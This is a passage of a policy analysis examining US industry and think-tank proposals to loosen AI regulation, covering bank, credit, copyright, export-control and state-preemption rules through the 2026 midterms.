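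R Street would still require manufacturers to demonstrate "equivalent or superior safety" to get an exemption. This condition is sensible, but it is closer to the precautionary principle than to Thierer's default.

### Government software, medical rules and the grid

FedRAMP and the Defense Department's approvals delay sales to government agencies but don't stop anyone from selling AI to the public. R Street argues that a one-time approval doesn't suit models that are retrained weekly, daily or constantly. This overstates how often most large language models change, because developers usually release a fixed version and replace it some months later. The complaint is still fair, since an 18-month review can easily outlast the version under review. Richards also says that adding an AI feature to an approved product often means restarting certification.

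The FDA already has a procedure that lets developers describe planned updates in advance, and Richards wants the agency to use it more widely. Some of the Chamber's other medical complaints concern rules on paper copies of prescribing information, paper medication guides and paper notices about generic drugs. Those rules may well be outdated, but they have little to do with AI.

One of the Chamber's less noticed requests would help safety research. Criminal laws against child sexual abuse material may prevent testers from checking whether a model will produce it, so Richards asked for a narrow exemption for tests meant to stop such output.

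R Street wrote that more than 2,600 gigawatts of proposed generating capacity were waiting to connect to the grid, over twice the United States' existing capacity. That figure overstates the lost supply, because developers withdraw most of the projects that enter these queues. But a wait of up to five years is a serious obstacle for a data centre that needs 500 megawatts. Richards also blamed construction permits and supported the nationwide water permit proposed in the AI Action Plan.

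R Street's remedy partly conflicts with its free-market principles. The group wants federal regulators to override state and local policies that treat data centres worse than other large electricity users. It also wants Congress to let those regulators put "critical AI infrastructure" ahead of other projects in the queue.

### Bank rules: withdrawn in April, partly replaced in November

Banks have seen the clearest change. On April 17, 2026, federal regulators replaced SR 11-7, their 2011 guidance on model risk. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, says the new guidance sets no enforceable standards. Examiners will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it. The regulators expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The Chamber got more than it requested, since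 Richards had asked only for relief for low-risk models.

But the new guidance left out generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own) because they were "novel and rapidly evolving". American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticized it for leaving bankers to sort out many AI questions. Although the guidance removed one barrier, it arguably worsened another, the lack of clarity.

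On November 4 the comptroller's office filled part of the gap with *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026), a framework for bank examiners. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI and its growing capabilities. The framework has sixteen components, including human oversight, testing, privacy and documentation. It advises examiners to consider what would happen if a system failed, not just how advanced it is. A simple program that can move money may need more control than a sophisticated model that only helps with drafting. This is close to the sorting by risk that Richards wanted, and it required new guidance.

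The Chamber's complaint about suspicious-activity reports was inconsistent. Richards wrote that regulations require humans to review and file the reports, but then wrote that fully automated filing is neither clearly permitted nor clearly prohibited. If the second statement is right, banks need an answer from regulators more than a change in the law. The April bulletin withdrew a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering, but that does not settle whether filing can be fully automated.

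The request on financial privacy is also partly for reassurance. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act already lets banks share data to prevent fraud, but Richards complains that lawyers take a long time to confirm that an exception applies.

### What a refused borrower could lose

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a law from the 1970s, forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex and other characteristics. It also entitles a refused applicant to specific reasons for the refusal. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, a lender has to give the main reasons, such as a short credit history or too much debt, and can't simply say that the applicant's score was too low.

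Richards argues that this duty keeps lenders from using complex models whose results are hard to explain. Such results can indeed be hard to explain. Suppose a lender approves anyone who scores at least 600, and an applicant scores 560. Removing a late payment from her record would add 10 points, and so would a longer credit history. Both changes together would add 50, because the model treats the combination as a warning sign.

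One common method of explaining a model averages the effect of each change over the possible orders of the changes. Removing the late payment adds 10 points if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so its average contribution is 25 points, and the same is true of the short history. Both reasons are accurate, but if the applicant fixes only one problem, she gains 10 points and the lender refuses her again. This can't happen with a traditional scorecard that adds up points for each factor.

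A lender could deal with this by explaining its decision better, in this case by telling her that it would approve her if she fixed both problems. The Chamber proposed a safe harbor instead. Richards wrote that the safe harbor would let lenders use modern tools "under internal governance systems" while still meeting the act's transparency requirements, but did not say what the borrower would receive.

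Whether the proposal is good depends on that detail. A narrow safe harbor could protect a lender that tests its explanations carefully and still sends specific reasons, even if one later proves slightly wrong. But if the safe harbor is broad, the lender could rely on its internal checks instead of giving specific reasons.

Suppose the late payment belonged to someone else with the same name. Under the broad version, the applicant would learn only that the lender had used an approved model to refuse her, so she wouldn't know what to dispute. If she then took a five-year, $20,000 car loan at 14 percent instead of 9 percent, she would pay about $3,000 more in interest. The Fair Credit Reporting Act would still entitle her to see her credit report if the lender had used it, but that would help less if the mistake were in other data.

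The Chamber also wants discrimination claims over AI to require proof of intent. Under that rule, if a model rejected a borrower because of something closely correlated with her race, a statistical pattern would not be enough to win her case. With a broad safe harbor as well, she might have no specific reason for the denial that she could dispute.

### NetChoice's list and the new chip rule

Hedger's filing for NetChoice had little on cars, banks or hospitals. It began with policies left over from the Biden administration, including the Labor Department's principles on AI and workers and the voluntary commitments from AI companies. The department had already taken the principles off its website. Hedger still wanted a formal withdrawal, arguing that even a dormant policy creates uncertainty and that states or a later president might copy it. That is possible, but a dormant policy is a small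 burden compared with an 18-month security review.

Hedger argued for revising NIST's voluntary risk framework because states build it into their laws. Colorado's 2024 AI law, for example, gave companies that followed the framework a defence against enforcement. The filing also quoted a law firm's description of a California bill on frontier models as if the bill were in force, but Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed it in September 2024, more than a year before Hedger filed.

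NetChoice also wanted the government to undo Biden-era changes to merger review, which it said had more than quadrupled the paperwork and added $350 million in filing costs. Start-up investors often hope to sell to a larger company, so slower mergers could discourage them from investing. Hedger also asked the government to settle its antitrust cases against large technology companies, which amounted to asking for leniency towards NetChoice's own members. These groups usually say that technology-neutral laws should deal with AI's harms, and antitrust law is one of those laws. The Google case suggests that it can adapt, since the judge rejected the Justice Department's most aggressive remedies in September 2025 partly because generative AI had given Google new competitors.

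The last large item was the AI Diffusion Rule, Biden's limits on exports of advanced chips and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule but had not formally done so by October. NetChoice wanted a replacement that encouraged exports. CCIA warned against several bills that would add restrictions, including the Remote Access Act, which it said would reduce American firms' ability to rent out computing power.

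A regulation now imposes a restriction of that kind. Since November 19, 2026, companies have needed licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (November 2026). American suppliers may lose business, as CCIA feared, but the rule is meant to be a barrier. Chinese laboratories had been using Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without importing them, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026). Whether the rule is worthwhile depends on how much it slows those laboratories and how much it costs American firms, and CCIA's filing has no estimate of either.

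### Copyright, where the groups want to keep the law

R Street called copyright "perhaps the most significant impediment to AI development" and counted more than 50 lawsuits against AI companies. Both R Street and CCIA want to keep fair use, the doctrine that allows some copying without permission, but neither wants to repeal copyright law. In fair use cases, courts consider, among other things, the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original.

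R Street argues that training should count as fair use because a model learns patterns from a text rather than reproducing it, and that ordinary copyright law can deal with any output that copies a work. It also rejects the "market dilution" theory advanced by the US Copyright Office, which holds that a flood of AI-written novels can harm novelists even if no AI-written novel copies a particular book. R Street calls this competition and says photography and sound recording disrupted creative markets too. But unlike the makers of those technologies, AI developers copied the novelists' own books to build the competing product. The News/Media Alliance, which represents publishers, asked the administration to promote licensing instead, according to Axios.

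CCIA argues that licensing would be ruinously expensive, but its arithmetic is unconvincing. It estimates that a fee of a tenth of a cent per work would cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. At that rate, 1 billion works would cost $1 million and 100 billion would cost $100 million. Large AI companies could afford either, though a small developer might not. CCIA argues more convincingly that finding and paying billions of owners could cost more than the fees.

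Courts have not settled whether training AI on copyrighted work is fair use. In June 2025 two California judges found fair use for AI companies, although one said that such copying would often be illegal. On September 29, 2026, a federal appeals court ruled that ROSS Intelligence had not made fair use of Westlaw's case summaries when it trained a rival legal search tool, which the court distinguished from generative AI. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle separate claims over pirated books. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, November 2026) reports these outcomes. Suits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending that month, according to *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Authors Alliance, November 2026).

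### Keeping the aims and changing the means

Much of what the groups asked for would add to the government's work. The Chamber's filing lists ten "specific regulatory barriers" but doesn't ask for the outright repeal of any of them. Richards asked for exemptions, electronic delivery, updated guidance and safe harbors, and elsewhere for more technical staff at agencies. R Street wanted new voluntary guidance on investigating crashes, disclosing security flaws and developing AI securely. Hedger asked for a national privacy law. CCIA proposed that agencies regularly check whether their rules still work, and conceded that a small cost to AI would not justify scrapping a rule with large benefits.

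The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, urged OSTP to withdraw the inquiry. Its *Comments from the Electronic Privacy Information Center* described existing laws as "a necessary protection" for people affected by AI. EPIC pointed out, correctly, that OSTP's six questions asked which rules hinder AI but not where people need more protection. It also argued that removing rules punishes companies that spent money complying with them. This objection is weaker because it would apply to repealing almost any costly rule, even a useless one. Axios reported that the Center for Democracy and Technology, another civil liberties group, had a narrower worry that officials might treat civil rights laws as a "regulatory mismatch".

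The groups say they would keep each rule's purpose and change only how companies meet it. R Street said its reforms would "maintain underlying policy objectives", and OSTP had asked for changes of that kind. The claim is convincing for brake pedal rules, because a regulator can test whether a car stops. It is much less convincing for credit rules, because the explanation is part of what the law gives the borrower. EPIC's alternative, withdrawing the inquiry, would not have helped researchers who need legal protection to test models for child abuse material.

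## Overriding state AI laws and resisting new federal controls

These groups have spent much of their effort asking Congress to pass a law that would preempt, or override, state AI laws. States write most of the American rules that apply specifically to AI. CCIA knew of no federal regulation in force that harmed AI development, but in 2025 it tracked more than 1,100 proposed state AI laws, nearly 200 of which passed.

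### The patchwork argument

The groups call the result a "patchwork" of differing state laws that a company must follow all at once. CCIA argues that every additional set of rules raises costs, which keeps new firms out and takes money from research at existing ones. In *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Thierer (2025) wrote that state bills on discrimination by AI relied on terms such as "consequential decisions" and "high-risk" but defined them inconsistently, and that many bills even defined AI itself differently.

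These differences would hurt small firms most. If each state's law cost a company $20,000 a year in legal advice and paperwork, complying in ten states would cost $200,000. That is 10 percent of revenue for a company with $2 million in sales but 0.02 percent for one with $1 billion.

But the count of bills exaggerates the problem. More than four in five failed, and CCIA concedes that the bills varied widely in their effects. A law on political deepfakes and a law on hiring software don't conflict. Neither CCIA nor Thierer gives the useful number, which would be how many laws impose different duties on the same product.

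CCIA insists that a federal law be a ceiling as well as a floor, so that states could not add stricter rules. For example, California gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a serious safety incident, while New York will allow 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). New York could keep its shorter deadline if Congress set 15 days as a floor, but not if Congress also made it a ceiling. CCIA is right that a floor alone would leave the differences in place, but a developer could satisfy both states by reporting within 72 hours, so this difference is less serious than a conflict in which one state requires what another forbids.

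The Chamber's Richards wants Congress to preempt state AI laws, with an exception for insurance, which states have traditionally regulated. Insurers are used to dealing with 50 state regulators, so they can evidently tolerate a patchwork of rules.

### Thierer's moratorium and the House's version

Thierer preferred comprehensive preemption but doubted that Congress could agree on it, so in April 2025 he proposed a "learning period moratorium", a temporary ban on certain new federal, state and local AI rules. Existing laws on civil rights, product recalls and deceptive practices would still apply. At a minimum, the ban would stop states from regulating the power or capabilities of frontier models, as California's SB 1047 would have done if Governor Newsom had not vetoed it. Thierer also wanted the ban to cover laws on AI discrimination, such as Colorado's.

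Thierer argued that a moratorium would serve as a learning period, giving small firms and open-source developers room to grow while officials found out which problems needed regulation. But his proposal didn't require companies to report accidents or test results, which would have helped officials learn, and it would have stopped states from learning by trying out different rules.

His precedents also suggest that temporary bans tend to last. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 began as a temporary limit on state taxes, and Congress made it permanent in 2016. A 2004 law that restrains federal safety rules for commercial spaceflight now runs until 2028, though it lets regulators restrict a design that has killed or seriously injured someone.

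In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium that would have barred states from enforcing "any law or regulation" regulating AI models or automated decision systems. Thierer had proposed stopping new rules at every level of government. The House version would also have suspended existing state AI laws, but it would have left federal agencies free to write rules. Senators tied their version to federal broadband money, then voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to drop it.

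### The federalism objection

A state senator objected in the New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off at the Knees* that the House's ban would have prevented states from acting even where AI caused measurable harm and no federal standard existed. The senator also thought the ban probably conflicted with the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers that the Constitution doesn't give the federal government.

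That argument is weak against preemption in general, because Congress has broad power over interstate commerce, but it is stronger against a bare moratorium. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court held that Congress may not simply order states not to pass laws. To preempt state law, Congress has to regulate private parties or give them rights, so whether a moratorium survives could depend on its wording.

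The groups reply that some state laws effectively govern the whole country. Kevin Frazier gave the best version of this reply in Lawfare, contrasting AI with pork. When California restricted the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, farmers could raise some pigs for California and others under different rules. But a developer can't train a separate model for each state, so one state's training requirements would apply everywhere.

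This is convincing for laws about training, but much less so for laws about use. A bank could use one program for applicants in Colorado and another elsewhere, though it might find this inconvenient.

The frontier AI laws states have passed are also milder than SB 1047. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that state legislators responded to the controversy over that bill partly by focusing more on transparency and less on liability. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. New York's duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the argument about start-ups hardly applies.

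All three states will also accept compliance with equivalent federal standards in place of some of their own requirements, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever they operate. The patchwork of frontier laws therefore looks manageable for now, but the burden will grow in 2028, when Illinois begins to require annual independent audits.

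### Abundance's proposals and the December order

Abundance's experts wanted the president to act without waiting for Congress. In their March 2025 filing, Chilson and Smith proposed several ways to restrain the states and protect developers:

- **Federal money:** Agencies would explain which AI rules make a state ineligible for federal programmes, and give priority in permitting to projects in "AI-friendly" states.
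- **Lawsuits:** The Justice Department would support private suits under the dormant Commerce Clause. This is the doctrine that states may not discriminate against interstate trade or burden it unduly, even where Congress has passed no law.
- **Liability:** Congress would limit the liability of general-purpose model developers for damage that other people cause with their models. It could also create a safe harbor, exempting developers from other requirements if they follow a set of light-touch practices.
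- **A "right to compute":** Government could restrict the ownership or lawful use of computing resources only where this was demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order with measures similar to the proposals on funding and lawsuits. It created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with burdensome ones. The order did not include the liability limit or the right to compute. Senator Cynthia Lummis had proposed a narrower liability shield, the RISE Act, in June 2025, but Congress has not passed it. Montana enacted a right to compute in 2025.

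An executive order can't preempt state law by itself, and Trump's does not seem to have deterred the states. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported six months after the order that states were regulating AI more and more. Mittelsteadt of the Cato Institute had predicted in 2025 that threats to withhold AI funding would fail. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a single national framework, which Cato welcomed as a light-touch division of authority between the states and the federal government.

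The lawsuits face an obstacle in a 2023 Supreme Court ruling, which upheld California's pork law and rejected the argument that a state law is invalid merely because it changes how people do business elsewhere. A challenger would have to show something more, such as favouritism towards local companies or a burden on trade that clearly exceeds the local benefits.

Abundance's liability proposal fits badly with permissionless innovation's reliance on the courts. Chilson and Smith argue that developers don't control how others use their models, and they point to a New York deepfake law that targets the people who make and spread the content. That approach works when the victim can find the culprit. But if a criminal gang abroad uses a model to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital can't realistically sue the gang, and only the developer could have changed the model. A liability limit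 would leave the hospital with the loss even if the developer had been careless.

### What Colorado's law would cost

Richards cites a report by the Common Sense Institute, a pro-business research group, for the claim that Colorado's SB 205 would eliminate up to 40,000 jobs and reduce the state's output by nearly $7 billion. The law covers AI used in important decisions about jobs, housing, credit, health care and several other services. It requires developers and users of these systems to take reasonable care against discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 while asking Congress for a national approach.

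Richards does not state the modelling assumptions behind these totals or the period they cover. Each is a little over 1 percent of the state's total, which is a lot for one law.

Another of Richards' figures casts doubt on the $7 billion estimate. He writes that California's new privacy rules on automated decisions will cost businesses $500 million in compliance. California's economy is about seven times the size of Colorado's, so a similar burden in Colorado would cost about $70 million, one-hundredth of the estimate. The comparison is rough, because lost output includes knock-on effects and SB 205 imposes some duties that California's rules don't. But paperwork can hardly account for a hundredfold difference, so most of the loss would have to come from companies using much less AI or leaving Colorado. Estimating that requires guessing how useful AI will be and how many companies would give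 it up.

There has been little chance to compare the estimate with results. Colorado's legislature postponed the law's start from February to June 30, 2026. By October the dispute had reached the courts, and Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* called Colorado "the test case" in the fight between the states and Washington.

### Discrimination without intent

The Chamber also objects that SB 205 could make a company liable for unequal results that nobody intended, which lawyers call disparate-impact liability. Richards wants claimants to prove intent and to show that the model used information about a protected characteristic such as race. He argues that statistical gaps can come from harmless noise, and that fear of lawsuits would discourage companies from using accurate models. He also quotes Polis, who wrote that discrimination laws "generally focus on prohibiting intentional conduct".

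Polis's description leaves out a large part of civil rights law. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court held that federal employment law also covers practices that disproportionately exclude one group without a business justification. Congress wrote that rule into law in 1991.

A statistical gap can start such a case but doesn't settle it. Suppose hiring software passes 300 of 1,000 white applicants and 150 of 1,000 Black applicants, partly because it favours people who live near the office. Chance would rarely produce a gap this large. The employer can defend the software by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business, perhaps because people with long commutes soon quit. The applicants can still win if another test would work as well with a smaller gap.

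Civil rights advocates respond to the Chamber that software has no intentions. A model can also reproduce past discrimination through addresses or job histories, even if it is given no data on race. Richards' conditions would defeat most such claims.

Richards is also asking for AI to be exempt from technology-neutral law, since an employer that got the same results from a paper test would still be liable. Thierer and CCIA, by contrast, cite existing discrimination law as a reason not to write new AI rules.

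A better argument against SB 205 is that existing law already covers much of this discrimination, so the new paperwork may add little. The best reply is that rejected applicants can't see one another's results, so a company that has to examine its own software may find a problem that none of them could.

### Controls from a friendly administration

In 2026 the groups had to respond to new controls from an administration they had praised. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a "remarkable shift" among Trump officials after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the resulting arrangement as licensing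 in practice.

Chilson and Thierer objected within two days. According to the R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of 'ad hoc' AI regulation* (2026), they wrote that the escalation was "nothing to celebrate", even for people who disagreed with Anthropic's regulatory strategy. They expected "arbitrary, unexplained" use of export powers to make companies delay new models. At Cato, Londoño's *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (2026) suggested that the approach might be worse than an "FDA for AI". In October, Londoño's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (2026) argued that the government's power to punish AI companies needs clear limits because it threatens protected speech.

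This is one of the groups' best arguments, and people who want strict regulation could accept it, because a developer can't comply with a standard that officials won't explain. But the remedy may be more law. If Congress required officials to publish their criteria, finish each review by a deadline and allow appeals, they would have less reason to improvise with export controls.

Writing for Cato in *Is There a Federal AI Framework?*, Huddleston (2026) similarly argued that any framework should come from Congress rather than from the states or "impermanent" executive orders. Abundance's experts, by contrast, had asked for an executive order against state laws.

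### What the groups would accept in exchange for preemption

Huddleston was writing about a bipartisan draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, the Great American AI Act. It would preempt state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Frontier developers would undergo outside audits and could pay up to $1 million a day for violating the audit rules. Hedger said NetChoice supported the effort in general but objected to the "aggressive auditing regime" and to data-sharing requirements that could expose trade secrets, ArcaMax reported. Bullock called the draft the best federal frontier safety framework yet proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good.

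Press reports in June said the White House might offer technology companies some preemption if they supported a package of online-safety bills. The R Street Institute's *AI Preemption in Exchange for Unconstitutional Online Safety Bills* (2026) called this a bad deal. R Street said one of the bills, the Kids Online Safety Act, would give the government influence over what platforms show users. Another bill would make app stores verify every user's age. R Street also feared "Swiss cheese" preemption, which would leave existing state rules in place and add federal ones.

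CCIA has challenged state versions of the app store bill in court, so it has reason to share R Street's dislike of the package. But a company might reasonably accept age checks to escape costly AI rules, while a think tank that opposes both has little to gain from that trade.

These groups would be unlikely to welcome the bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. It would pause advanced AI development indefinitely, create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, and set prison sentences of up to 20 years for certain violations. In *The Sanders-Casar "Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act" is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), the R Street Institute warned of damage to innovation, free speech and national security. It also argued that the bill contradicted Sanders' earlier plans to fund public programmes from AI companies' profits, since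 a pause would shrink those profits.

The concern about concentrated power is serious, because a single department would control a technology that people use to write and speak. The apparent contradiction is less damaging, because someone can consistently want to share the profits from today's AI and prevent the development of something far more powerful.

### The split over transparency rules

The clearest disagreement among the think tanks is over the California, New York and Illinois laws. In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026), John Bailey calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Thierer agrees about the speed but wanted to bar states from regulating frontier models at all. The speed of change better supports Bailey's conclusion, because officials who can't predict what will go wrong need information from developers,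 and a published safety framework supplies some without dictating how to build a model.

Not all AEI writers share that emphasis. Howell (2026) argues in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* that managing risks in the industries that use AI is just as important, and that frontier developers can't be expected to manage risks alone.

Cato's position lies between Bailey's and Thierer's, in that it would consider a federal statute on frontier AI if the statute replaced state laws. Londoño (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed a voluntary agreement between the White House and leading AI companies as a step towards self-regulation, though the agreement left questions unanswered. The same month, Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat who wants federal agencies to lead the testing of frontier models, proposed a framework. Londoño (2026),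 in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, said a federal framework could help consumers and industry, but only if it was "unifying" and preemptive.

The trade associations are closer to Cato than to Thierer. NetChoice was willing to work on a federal bill with real duties for developers, and objected mainly to audits and data sharing. CCIA accepted that California had made its privacy rules "more reasonable" by requiring risk assessments only for systems that make significant decisions about people, rather than for all AI training. Large companies can accept moderate rules if they are uniform and predictable, and many already publish safety frameworks. Thierer worries more about the start-ups and open-source developers that might come later.

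### After the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, which made a deregulatory federal law much less likely. In the R Street Institute's *What the Midterms Mean for Technology and AI* (2026), Thierer predicted investigations and subpoenas rather than comprehensive legislation. He expected states to keep passing laws about chatbots, deepfakes and algorithmic pricing, and to begin regulating robots.

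Londoño (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, was more hopeful. Many new members want strict regulation, but a bill also has to survive Trump's veto, so Londoño thinks the two sides could settle on a light-touch law. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, also thinks a federal standard is possible but expects the patchwork of state laws to continue.

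The veto lets each side block a bill, so Congress could reach a compromise or pass nothing. Stalemate would be worse for the groups than for their opponents, because states can keep legislating without Congress. Democrats therefore have little reason to agree to preemption without substantial concessions, which may include the audits that NetChoice disliked in June.
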